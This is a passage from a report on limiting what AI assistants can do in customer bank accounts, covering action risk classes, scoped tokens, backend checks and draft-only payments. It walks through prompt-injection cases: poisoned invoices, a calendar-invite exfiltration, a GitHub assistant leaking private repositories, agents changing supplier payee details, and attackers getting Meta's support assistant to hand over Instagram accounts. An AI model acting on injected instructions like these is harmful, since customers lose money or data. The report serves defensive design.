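# Read-only defaults and step-up authentication for AI assistants in customer bank accounts

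## What AI assistants do in bank accounts and how they can cause harm

An AI assistant in a bank account is a program that answers a customer's questions in ordinary language and can look up information or carry out tasks in the account. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Banks in Britain, Brazil, Singapore and elsewhere added such assistants to their apps in 2026. Some customers have also begun using assistants from other companies, known as outside agents, to access their accounts.

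An AI assistant with access to a customer's bank account can not only give wrong answers, as any chat assistant can, but also show the customer's finances to a stranger or send money to the wrong person. Two precautions address these risks. A read-only default lets the assistant look up information but not change anything until someone separately gives it permission. Step-up authentication requires a customer who has already logged in to provide fresh or stronger proof of identity before a particular action, such as a payment to someone new. How well each precaution works depends on where it is applied between the chat window and the bank's records.

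### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types "What did I spend on food last month?" The app sends the model this message, along with the system prompt (a block of standing instructions from the bank) and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the assistant can call, such as "list transactions" or "create payment". The model can only produce text, so it can't open the account itself. Instead, it writes a structured request to list grocery and restaurant transactions from 1 to 30 November. Ordinary software sends that request to the bank's systems, which return the matching rows. The software adds those rows to the model's input, and the model writes a reply with the total.

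*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the same loop. It identifies the tool call as the moment that matters for security, because that is when a written plan takes effect in another system. Its definition of a tool call covers reading as well as writing, so a balance lookup needs permission just as a payment does, though the stakes are lower.

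Software must present an access token with each request to the bank's systems. The token is a credential that usually expires quickly, and its scope lists what the software is permitted to do, which might be only "read transactions". The token depends on two decisions that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who someone is, and the customer completed it when logging in with a passcode or a fingerprint. Authorization determines whether that person, or a program working for them, may take a particular action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for the request it makes.

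Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, is to give each program only the permissions its task requires. Under this rule, an assistant asked how much a customer spent on food last month could only read that customer's transactions, and only last month's if the bank's systems can restrict access by date.

Now the same customer types "Pay my landlord." The message takes the same path, but the model has to work out details the customer didn't give, including who the landlord is (probably from past payments), how much to send and which account to use. It then produces a "create payment" call with those values. If the token's scope covers reading only, the bank's systems refuse the call, whatever the model wrote. If the scope includes payments, the money leaves the account unless another rule stops it.

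The two requests also show why least privilege is harder to apply here than in ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. The permissions an assistant needs depend on what the customer has just typed. Resetting the conversation before each new task would be secure, the paper notes, but the assistant would lose the context that makes it useful. Without a reset, any untrusted text that the model picked up while answering the food question is still in its context when it gains the ability to make payments.

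### What bank assistants could do in 2026

The least powerful assistants have no access to accounts. BBVA, a Spanish bank, offers an app inside ChatGPT that lets users in Germany and Italy compare its accounts, cards and savings products and follow links to its website. App Tracker's *BBVA* page reproduces the catalogue entry, which describes the app as "Information only (no account access or transactions)". Fifth Third, a large US bank, has an app that does slightly more. When customers type "replace card" or "transfer funds", it takes them to the right screen, a chatbot or a member of staff. The bank describes this as a first step towards assistants that complete the task themselves.

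Assistants also read account data to answer customers' questions. *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* (Chee, 2026) reported that Trust Bank, a digital bank in Singapore, had launched Trust AI Ask, which answers questions about card spending by merchant, by category or on a trip abroad. Another Singaporean bank, OCBC, planned to start testing a companion for questions about balances, payments and past transactions at the end of the year. One consultant told Chee that the transaction data had been in these apps for a decade and that the banks had only added a new way to access it. That helps explain why so many launches came so close together.

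In Britain, NatWest has moved cautiously. Its older assistant, Cora, handled 12.9 million retail conversations in 2025, according to NatWest Group's *Tech data and AI*. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow’s banking through technology* gives a first target of only 25,000 customers for the newer version, which runs on OpenAI's models and answers questions about recent spending.

Other assistants make changes for customers without paying anyone outside the bank. Chee reported that DBS, also in Singapore, planned to let retail customers block or replace cards and request fee waivers by chat as early as November 2026. Revolut (2026) launched an assistant called AIR in Britain in April. It can freeze a lost card, manage subscriptions and help customers buy a mobile data plan from Revolut itself. Revolut's *Getting started with AIR* calls it an "execution engine" and suggests blocking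 a merchant as a task to try. The company also promises that AIR reaches only data that the customer can already see, but this doesn't limit what AIR may do. Ulster Bank also uses Cora, which can help customers there change their address, phone number or email and can give a PIN reminder.

Starling, a British app-based bank, lets its assistant arrange transfers, but the examples it gives stay within the customer's own account. In Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026), a customer who wants £500 for a trip to Paris asks how much to save each month and has the assistant set up automatic transfers to a dedicated "Space", a pot for savings or bills. Customers have to opt in. Finn, the assistant at the Dutch bank bunq, comes closer to paying other people. When a customer uploads a receipt or document, Finn fills in the invoice details and sets up the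 payment, according to Silicon Canals' *bunq upgrades AI assistant*.

Brazil has gone furthest in letting customers move money through AI assistants. Bloomberg's *WhatsApp, Generative AI Propel Brazil Into the Future of Finance* (2025) named PicPay, Itaú and Nubank among the first firms to use generative AI to let customers transfer money inside a WhatsApp chat. By February 2026 Itaú had opened its version to all its customers (Itaú Unibanco, *Itaú avança 35% em velocidade de implantações tecnológicas em 2025*, 2026). In July the bank launched a broader assistant, ia.i, that answers questions and handles payments through Pix, the country's instant payment system (Itaú Unibanco, 2026). It started with about 300,000 customers, and the bank expected to extend it to all customers by the end of the year. The app still sends customers to an ordinary screen when that is more efficient.

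Bank of America's assistant, Erica, can help customers send money over the Zelle payment network, lock debit cards and place trades. Yet the bank's *Erica®, your virtual financial assistant, is here for you* states that Erica uses no large language model. Software matches the customer's words to an intent and picks a response from a fixed set. Customers could therefore pay by chat before the current assistants existed. In the current assistants, the component that chooses the action composes its own requests after reading whatever text it receives.

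Most of these descriptions come from the banks, whose announcements cover abilities in much more detail than safeguards. Outside agents are allowed to do less than the banks' own products, at least in the United States. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in October 2026 several of the largest US banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

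### Four routes to harm

Harm can start with the model, an impostor using the account, the real customer, or an outsider who never logs in.

AI assistants probably cause harm most often by misunderstanding a request, with no attacker involved. "Pay my landlord" is ambiguous if the customer has recently moved and the old landlord still appears in the payment history. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that people often underspecify their tasks, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs because the model samples its words partly at random. A request that worked once may therefore fail the next time. Customers interact with Erica, Bank of America's assistant, nearly 200 million times a quarter, according to the bank. If a language-model assistant with that much traffic misread one request in ten thousand, it would get about 20,000 wrong every quarter.

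An impostor needs no technical skill to misuse an assistant. Someone who picks up an unlocked phone or logs in with a stolen password can use everything the assistant offers, and can ask in one sentence for a summary that would otherwise take many screens to assemble. If the assistant can also change the phone number on file, the impostor may be able to divert the bank's security codes. The model cannot reliably detect the impostor, because a thief's typed request can look exactly like the customer's. Outside agents make detection harder, because even legitimate requests then come from a program. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported the view of two industry leaders that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

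Customers themselves may try to manipulate the assistant. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is direct when the attacker types it into the chat. A customer might claim to be a bank engineer running a test, or say that new rules have replaced the old ones, to see another person's transactions or get a fee waiver the bank would not otherwise grant. Because the customer has logged in legitimately, the bank has to rely on authorization rather than authentication to prevent this.

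In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the model will later retrieve, so the attacker does not need to log in to the customer's account. For example, an invoice that a customer uploads for payment could include an instruction, in small print, to use a different account number. Even the short reference that a sender attaches to an incoming payment can contain such instructions. The customer sees nothing unusual in the request or the answer.

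The attack works because the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of the invoice as text in a single context. A developer can't simply switch off the model's tendency to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the same tendency makes assistants useful. A model learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation, and it may rightly widen a task after finding something relevant. In their account, a helpful adjustment differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem to web pages that load scripts from other sites. Browsers made that tolerable by tracking the source of each script and limiting what it could access, but current assistants have no reliable equivalent of either protection.

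Security researchers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate powers, and someone induces it to use them on behalf of a person who lacks them. The attacker who wrote the poisoned invoice has no right to move the customer's money, but uses the invoice to induce the assistant, which has that power, to move it.

Surapani and colleagues explain prompt injection by ranking the parties to a request by authority. The human user, the source of all authority, is at the top, followed by the organization that runs the system, the main model, any helper models, and finally the tools and data stores. Authority should only decrease down the ranking. But text also flows back up from data stores, and in an email inbox, their example, that text includes messages written by strangers. Injection happens when text from the bottom of the ranking takes effect with the user's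 authority. They therefore call it a way around authorization, whereas others treat it mainly as a weakness in the model. In their scheme, a check on a tool call has to establish both what the user delegated and whether the content that prompted the call was allowed to do so.

A bank that sees prompt injection purely as a model weakness will wait for a better model, when it could treat the problem as a gap in authorization and start fixing it now with tools it already has.

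### Why the system prompt cannot guard the account

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the system prompt, such as never to reveal another customer's data or pay a new payee without asking. Such instructions help, and a bank should include them, but they cannot serve as the access control because attackers target the model that is supposed to follow them.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe this in terms of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security rests. In conventional systems those parts behave the same way every time. Processors, for instance, can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there ever runs as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine a mark that worked only with some probability. A language model in that role might correctly refuse 99% of forbidden requests, and attackers would then concentrate on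 the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, and three hundred about 95%. Real attackers may do better, since they can search systematically for harmless-looking wording that gets through. Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software will always follow a rule, but nobody can prove this for the model. The researchers think a provable defence on such a foundation may be impossible.

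Models keep improving, and one that refuses 99.99% of attacks would let through far fewer than one that refuses 99%. Christodorescu and colleagues consider hardening the model worthwhile but rarely enough alone. Just as a bank locks its vault even if it trusts its cashiers, it can limit the assistant with a backend check, a rule that the bank's ordinary software enforces outside the model, whatever text the model produces. If the assistant's token carries no permission to pay, the software refuses the payment request even when an injection has fooled the model.

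Backend checks also have limits. Christodorescu and colleagues note that for assistants that work by clicking around a screen, rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, because software can't tell from a click what it will do. A bank that builds its own assistant can instead give it a short list of tools with clear meanings. A call to "create payment", for example, includes the payee and the amount in a form that software can test. These tests can establish that the customer is entitled to make a payment, but only the customer can confirm that they meant to make it.

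Four limits follow from this. Separation keeps lookups and changes apart, so that a conversation about food spending can't be used to make a payment. Restricted tools give the assistant only reading functions until the bank or the customer grants it more. Roles tie every permission to the particular customer and to what that person may do with the account, whether as owner, joint holder or a company's bookkeeper. Step-up authentication requires the customer to prove their identity again before an action with serious consequences.

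## Sorting account actions by the harm they can do

All four limits depend on knowing which actions are dangerous. Before writing any access rules, a bank needs to list everything its assistant could cause to happen in an account and sort the list by potential harm.

### Making the list

The list should start from the tools the assistant can call, because the features a bank advertises may cover only part of what those tools do. An "update profile" tool might change a customer's display name, but also the phone number that receives security codes. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to a stronger one, handles this by rating each call together with its arguments (the values the model fills in). A narrow search and a bulk export can then get different ratings even if they use the same tool. A bank can give each kind of call its own line in the list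 or, better, split the tool in two.

Tools that accept a destination, such as an email address or an account number, need particular care. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran prompt-injection attacks on an office assistant after a defence had removed its email-sending tool. In one run, the assistant still sent the attacker's message out by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark scored that run as a successful defence because it checked only for an email. This happened once, with an old and inexpensive model, but a bank could easily make the same oversight. Payment references and dispute forms can also carry information out of an account.

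Each action then goes into one of six classes:

1. Public information, which is the same for everyone, such as interest rates.
2. Account reads, which show a customer's data and change nothing.
3. Drafts, which commit nothing until the customer submits them outside the chat.
4. Reversible changes, which the customer can quickly put back as they were.
5. Money leaving the account, whether now, on a set date or every month.
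6. Changes to credentials, contact details or payees. These are access changes, for short, because they affect who can get into the account or where its money and security codes go.

An action that fits two classes goes into the later one. A read-only assistant gets tools from the first two classes and perhaps the third. The bank withholds the other tools or requires stronger authentication before the assistant can use them.

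### Four tests

Banks should first sort actions by whether they can be undone. Owiredu-Ashley counts an action as reversible only if the system offers an operation that restores the earlier state, such as discarding a draft. By that standard, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is reversible. An instant payment to someone else is not, because getting the money back depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank. Nobody can undo a disclosure either, because someone who has seen a customer's salary will still know it after the bank ends the session.

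Next, the bank has to work out the most that the customer could lose over a whole conversation or a whole day. A limit on each payment doesn't cap this total if the assistant can call the payment tool repeatedly. With a limit of £100 per payment, fifty calls could move £5,000.

Some actions do little harm themselves but make more harmful ones possible. Adding a payee moves no money, but it may be the only step a fraudster has to complete before making a payment. Reviewers who look at one action at a time can miss this. Owiredu-Ashley asked three leading models to grade recorded attacks by severity, and the models' grades closely matched those from a fixed set of rules. But all three underrated every attack that escalated from one harmful action to a worse one.

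The last test is who would bear the loss. For a payment, this often depends on whether local law considers the customer to have authorized it, which may be harder to settle when an assistant initiated the payment. Applying this test also keeps a bank from rating actions by its own exposure. A bank should never put an action in a milder class because its own loss would be small. For example, if an assistant reveals a customer's new address to an abusive former partner, the bank may lose nothing.

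The table applies these tests to fifteen common actions. The entries are judgements about an ordinary personal account, and liability in particular varies by country.

| Action | Class | Can anyone undo it? | Most the customer could lose | What it makes possible | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a savings rate | Public information | Yes, with a correction | A little interest | Nothing | Customer, or bank if it misled them |
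| Show balance and recent transactions | Account read | No | Privacy | A convincing scam call | Customer |
| List saved payees | Account read | No | Privacy, including the payees' | Posing as a payee | Customer and payees |
| Export a year of statements | Account read | No | A full financial history | Identity fraud | Customer, or a lender who trusts the documents |
| Fill in a payment for the customer to send | Draft | Yes | Nothing until sent | A wrong payment, if the customer doesn't check | Nobody until sent |
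| Move money between own accounts | Reversible change | Yes | A fee or a missed bill | Larger payments from the account that receives it | Customer |
| Freeze a card | Reversible change | Yes | Declined purchases | Nothing | Customer |
| Submit a card dispute | Reversible change | Partly | Service from the merchant | A refund the customer may not be owed | Merchant, bank or customer |
| Pay a saved payee | Money leaving | Only if the payee cooperates | The balance, up to any limit | Nothing further | Customer or bank |
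| Set up a standing order | Money leaving | Future payments only | Every payment until someone notices | Repeated losses | Customer or bank |
| Unfreeze a card | Access change | Yes, but not the spending in between | The card's spending limit | Purchases with a stolen card | Customer or bank |
| Raise a payment limit | Access change | Yes, but not payments made meanwhile | Nothing directly | Larger payments | Customer or bank |
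| Add a payee | Access change | Yes, until a payment goes out | Nothing directly | Payments to a fraudster | Customer or bank |
| Change phone number or email | Access change | With difficulty | The whole account | Intercepting codes and resetting the password | Customer or bank |
| Reset the password | Access change | With difficulty | The whole account | Anything the customer can do | Customer or bank |

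### Hard cases

Freezing a card protects the customer, and a thief may spend more with every minute of delay, so a bank has good reason to let an assistant do it on a simple request. But a mistaken freeze could leave a traveller unable to pay for a hotel, and an attacker could inject an instruction to freeze cards just to cause trouble. Those harms mostly end when the customer lifts the freeze, so freezing counts as a reversible change. Unfreezing is an access change because it is what someone holding a stolen card would want. Freezing and unfreezing should therefore be separate tools. Cancelling a card for good is also an access change, since the customer loses a credential and has to wait for a new one.

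The table lists raising a payment limit as an access change because the limit may be the only thing that caps the loss from a fraudulent payment. If an assistant can both raise the limit and make payments, the cap gives no protection. This holds even though raising the limit moves no money, touches no password or payee, and can be reversed by the customer. Lowering a limit can stay among the reversible changes.

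A dispute asks the bank to reverse a card payment that the customer says was wrong or fraudulent. An assistant can draft one by filling in the merchant, date and amount, but submitting it makes an accusation in the customer's name. The customer can usually withdraw it, but by then the merchant may have closed the customer's account with them. The loss can also fall on the merchant, so a dishonest customer has a reason to persuade the assistant to make a claim that bank staff would have questioned. It is probably best for the assistant to write the claim and the customer to submit it.

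Exporting statements is a read because it changes nothing in the account. Still, a year of statements can show a customer's address, employer and regular payments, and a lender may accept them as proof of income. If the file opens only inside the banking app, the export is a large account read, but if the assistant can email it to any address typed into the chat, one request can send all this information to a stranger. The bank should then guard the export as strictly as a payment.

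### The Instagram account-recovery incident

Access changes are easy to underrate because companies tend to treat them as customer support. In March 2026, Meta announced a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could act for users as well as answer questions (Meta, 2026). Meta listed resetting passwords among its tasks, between managing privacy settings and updating profile settings. The assistant would perform these tasks on Facebook first and Instagram later, but Meta had already begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who needed help logging in to either service.

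Attackers were soon using it to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described the method, based on a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password.

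The attack required no clever wording. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reproduces a message in which the attacker wrote "Just link my new email address", gave the target's username and ended with a thank-you. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that the news site TechCrunch verified that the code had reached the hacker's mailbox. The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and that of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

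Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 17 April 2026 as the start of the breach and 31 May as the date of its discovery, so attackers had about six weeks. Once inside, they could read direct messages and find contact details, dates of birth and linked accounts. In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta described its count of 37 people in that state as an upper bound because the account owners may have made some of the logins themselves. The total is presumably an upper bound for the same reason.

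Press reports said hackers talked the assistant into handing over accounts. A security researcher told Krebs on Security that such bots are as eager to help and as easy to trick as human support staff. But Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in a separate code path. That code failed to check whether the email address from the chat matched the one on the account, so the system sent a password reset link to a stranger's address instead of rejecting the request.

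Both explanations fit the events, in which the assistant passed on a stranger's request and the software behind the assistant failed to stop it. Unlike the reporters, Meta could examine its own systems, but it also had an interest in presenting the failure as an ordinary bug. Meta's explanation is more useful to a bank because it points to a reliable remedy. A working backend check would have blocked every request that named a new address.

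The incident also shows why a list of actions has to specify each action's arguments. Sending a reset link to an address given in the chat, instead of the owner's address on file, lets whoever is typing take over the account.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from the owner's phone, stopped the takeovers. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that attackers could request resets on accounts with this protection but could not take them over. Meta wrote in its letter that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The protection worked because resetting the password did not remove the second factor. An attacker might get around it using a bank assistant that can change the phone number on file, as Ulster Bank's Cora can.

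Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made affected users pass a security check before getting back into their accounts, and promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool.

### How published schemes rate the same actions

Researchers have published several schemes for rating tools by risk, most of them for assistants in general. The schemes differ most on reading financial data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how models choose tools, puts it in the lowest of three tiers, along with ordinary searches. Owiredu-Ashley gives every read-only tool the lowest of seven grades. But in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), Ji, Wu and colleagues rate looking up bank account information and searching for a payee as "high" sensitivity, the same as transferring funds.

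These ratings serve different purposes. Owiredu-Ashley grades what an attack did to the system, and a lookup changes nothing. Ji and colleagues want to stop private data from flowing into outgoing email, so they need to mark it as sensitive at the source. They use a separate label to distinguish reading from carrying out a transaction. The six classes also make this distinction, which matters because a bank with only a sensitivity scale might have to require fresh authentication for every balance check. The table leaves out whether a tool's output could contain an attacker's text, which Ji and colleagues record and judged possible for a payee search.

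There is more agreement about access changes. *Beyond the Black Box* places password changes and resets in its top tier, and Owiredu-Ashley ranks giving someone new access above any other single action. Consumer Reports' *Security and Trust*, part of a standard for AI financial products, requires fresh authentication for both transfers and changes to account details. The table separates the two because a changed phone number can lead to many payments, while a single payment can cost no more than its amount.

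Some schemes are too coarse for a bank. *POLAR* (2026), a safety gate for tool calls, sorts requests into those that need no tools, those that only read and those that change something. This is enough for deciding when to enable the tools that make changes, but it groups freezing a card with resetting a password. *Do I Need the Cloud?* has four tiers but puts drafting an email in the same tier as renaming a file. In a bank, a draft payment is safer than even a reversible change, because it has no effect until the customer submits it.

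Developers are perhaps most likely to encounter the labels from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools. One optional label marks a tool as read-only, and another marks it as destructive rather than additive. Adding a payee is additive, so a developer could honestly label it non-destructive, and an app that relied on the label might then skip its warning. The project cautions that its labels are hints and cannot enforce anything.

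Yao, Yang and colleagues (*When Neither Side Confirms*, 2026) use a broader definition of "destructive" that includes moving money and sending messages. They estimated that 90% of destructive tools in the standard's public registry had no confirmation step of their own, which leaves it to the app to ask the user. In 60.7% of the pairings they examined of an app with a destructive tool, the app could by default run the tool without a person's approval. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if apps asked about every tool except those labelled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining cases were destructive tools that their developers had labelled as safe.

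Even careful people rate the same tool differently. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems rate 6,108 tools on a five-level scale, then settled the systems' largest disagreements themselves. A human expert who independently rated 150 of the tools chose the same level for only 60% of them. The larger gaps mainly involved tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated as riskier. Much of a bank's list falls into that category, though the bank can find out exactly what each of its tools returns. If two people sort the list separately, their disagreements will show which entries need a clearer description and which tools the bank should split.

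## Building an assistant that can only read

Once a bank has sorted the actions an assistant could take, it can build one that tells customers what they spent on food but can't pay their landlord. The bank has to enforce this limit in several places, because a mistake or an attack can defeat any single control.

### How a bank enforces read-only access

The first step is to design the tools, each of which should either look something up or change something, never both. For example, a "manage scheduled payments" tool becomes "list scheduled payments" and "change scheduled payment", and the read-only assistant gets only the first. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) took this further with a team of AI agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Alhindi split the bank tool into four functions and let one agent approve payments and another make them, so neither could pay anyone alone.

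A bank should also leave out general-purpose tools, such as one that runs any database query or sends any request to the bank's systems. The model generates the arguments for such a tool, so its output would determine whether a call reads the account or changes it.

A tool that fetches web pages also needs care, even though it seems only to read, because the web address it requests can carry account data to whoever runs the site. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested this on logs of simulated attacks. Exempting lookups of the user's own data from security checks did not increase the number of attacks that reached their harmful step. Exempting web page fetches as well raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%.

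Read-only tools give little protection if the token behind them can do more. Alhindi recounts an attack on an assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. While reading comments on a public project, the assistant found a comment with instructions to copy data from private projects into a public one. It could do this because its token covered every project. A bank should therefore issue the assistant its own token, with a scope such as "read balances" and "read transactions". If the assistant reused the token from the customer's login, it could do everything the customer can do in the app.

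*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares four ways to set this up. The first uses a broad token that identifies the user and the task but doesn't limit the actions. The second uses a scoped token that lists the permitted actions and the resources they apply to. The third also ties the scoped token to a cryptographic key. The fourth sends each request to a separate policy program and refuses the request if the reply is missing or malformed. In all four, the researchers set the permissions in advance and the model can't add to them.

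The token should also expire within minutes. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so a thief can act until it expires. Tying the token to a key helps, because the thief then needs the key too. The bank should also be able to cancel a token immediately. Arvanaghi (2026) writes in *Meow's AI Agent Banking Security Architecture* that customers of Meow, a company whose business accounts AI agents can operate, can revoke an agent's access from their dashboard instead of waiting for it to expire.

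The last layer is the backend check. The bank's systems have to check the token's scope on every request, so that they refuse a payment even if a developer has attached the "create payment" tool by mistake. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply an old rule called complete mediation, under which a system checks every attempt to use a resource, not just the first. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *Secure agent tool usage*, likewise calls for a policy check before every tool call, with the user's identity passed along. A refusal should also alert the bank's staff, because a read-only assistant that tries to make a payment either has a bug or is under attack.

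### Why hiding a tool is not enough

A quicker approach is to leave the payment tool off the list given to the model. This is safer than telling the model not to use the tool, but it doesn't remove the assistant's ability to make payments. If the token allows payments and the software runs any call with a valid tool name, an injected instruction only has to supply that name, and "create payment" is easy to guess.

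Alhindi tested blocking function calls separately from hiding functions from the model. The model could see every function, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, allowed calls only to those the task needed. Injected instructions led the model to try 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked them all. Attacks succeeded in 7% of cases, compared with 48% when the kernel allowed every call.

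Alhindi then replaced the model with an attacker's script to imitate a malicious plugin that had taken over the assistant. With every function allowed, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With the limits on, the kernel stopped 181 of those attacks. Hiding tools from the model would have stopped none of them, because the script didn't use the model.

Hiding tools is still useful because some ordinary tasks failed in Alhindi's tests when the model tried a function it could see but not use. A bank should therefore hide blocked tools so the model doesn't waste steps on them.

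### Letting the assistant draft a payment

The assistant can prepare a payment without being able to make one. When a customer types "Pay my landlord", the assistant finds the payee and the usual amount in past transactions. It then calls a "draft payment" tool, which opens the bank's ordinary payment screen with the fields filled in. The customer checks the details, corrects them if necessary and presses the button to pay, or closes the screen to cancel. If the customer pays, the app sends the payment using the customer's own login, with all the bank's usual limits and warnings, and the assistant's token never gains permission to pay.

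This holds only if the assistant can't press the button itself. The draft tool also shouldn't save a new payee or send the payment automatically after a delay.

A draft can still contain the wrong details. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt recommend in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) that the model settle its plan before it reads any outside data, so that an injection can't add a step. They acknowledge that an injection can still corrupt the data passed between steps. A poisoned invoice could put the attacker's account number into a draft the customer asked for.

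Alhindi's payment team shows how this can happen and how to prevent it. An email from a supplier's usual address contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account before approving the invoice. The agent that read email couldn't change payees, but it passed the note on, and in 23 of 40 runs the note reached the agent that managed payees. In 7 of those runs, that agent changed the account. No money was lost, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

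Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note did not reach any agent. A bank could treat uploaded invoices the same way and take the account number from the customer's saved payees instead of the document. If the payee is new, the customer can enter the details on the ordinary screen.

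### Choosing a default

A bank has to decide which of these powers a new customer's assistant starts with.

| Default | What the assistant can do | What a successful injection can do | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look things up | Mislead the customer or expose data | Make every change on the ordinary screens |
| Draft with approval | Look things up and prepare payments | Put a wrong payment in front of the customer | Check each payment |
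| Full autonomy | Look things up and pay | Send money, up to any limit | Notice afterwards |

Meow's published tiers are close to these three, though the company is the only source for them. According to Arvanaghi, a read-only agent can see balances, transactions and statements. An agent in the "request-to-spend" tier can also create transfers, spend on cards and send invoices, and a person has to approve its transfers while an approval policy is active. Customers have to opt in to full autonomy, which lets the agent pay without asking. The default is request-to-spend, so a new agent starts with more than read access.

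Meow's middle tier also gives the agent more power than drafting does. The agent can create a transfer with its own credentials, and the transfer then waits for approval, so the protection depends on the approval policy staying on. Arvanaghi lists card spending among the actions that wait for a person in one passage, but writes in another that spending limits and merchant restrictions replace approval. A customer should find out which is true before giving an agent a card.

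Approval is probably a better default for firms than for individuals. In a firm, the approver may be a colleague who didn't request the payment. A personal customer approves a payment moments after asking for it, and may see what they expect to see. Sharma and colleagues add that people can't realistically check a stream of small requests, so they turn on automatic approval. For a personal account, read-only is the safer starting point, and drafts are a sensible next step.

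Full autonomy can be reasonable for narrow jobs. Arvanaghi gives the example of running payroll for a fixed list of employees, after the assistant has been tested with planted instructions. This would be safer still if the bank's software enforced the list.

### Narrowing the tools for each task

A bank that lets its assistant make changes can still limit which ones are possible at any moment. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the tool that its current step requires. For example, while adding up a bill, the assistant has only a calculator, so it can't send an email even if the bill contains an instruction to do so.

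Zhang and colleagues would start a new copy of the model for each task and discard it afterwards. If an injected instruction told the model to wait until a later task provided the payment tool, the copy that read the instruction would be gone by then.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applies the split between reading and writing at every step. The system labels tools that change something as high-risk and the rest as low-risk. If the model proposes only low-risk calls, all the low-risk tools stay available. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just those tools. If it mixes the two, the high-risk calls wait for a later step. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call, based on a short summary of the task so far. Ordinary software filters the tools, but the summary draws on tool output, so an attacker's text might still influence the second model.

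Tool limits can't distinguish a payment to the landlord from a payment to a thief. Sharma and colleagues make the same criticism of token scopes, which can permit "transfer" but not "transfer $100 to Bob". They argue that more detailed scopes wouldn't solve this because there are too many possible amounts and payees. Some amounts also aren't known yet when the customer gives permission, as in "pay a quarter of my balance".

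Their alternative, PAuth, treats the customer's request as the permission. The request goes to both the bank and the assistant. Before the assistant acts, a model at the bank translates the request into a short program, and ordinary software turns the program into a rule for each expected call. The bank also signs the data it returns, so the assistant can't present an invented value as the bank's.

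In one test, a customer asked the assistant to refund the 10.00 that a friend had just sent. The resulting rule allowed only a payment of exactly 10.00 to the sender of the matching incoming payment. For any other amount or payee, the system would ask the customer. PAuth depends on the request being clear and the bank's model translating it correctly.

### What the experiments found

Most of these designs have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure both security and usefulness. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging app Slack, travel and banking. The banking part has 11 tools, 16 customer tasks and 9 attacker goals. One task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each customer task is paired with each attacker goal,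 which gives 144 of the benchmark's 629 attacks. Ordinary software checks the results, so an injection can't manipulate the grading.

In 2024, the most effective defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested was a simple tool filter. The model read the customer's request and chose the tools it would need before seeing any outside data. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5% for GPT-4o, then a leading model. It worked because many tasks only required reading, so the model left out the writing tools that the attacks needed. The filter couldn't help when the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, which was true in 17% of cases, or when the model couldn't know in advance which tools it would need.

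The table first gives that result as Shavit re-scored it on 76 of the tasks, then lists newer results. Each arrow goes from the undefended assistant's result to the defended assistant's.

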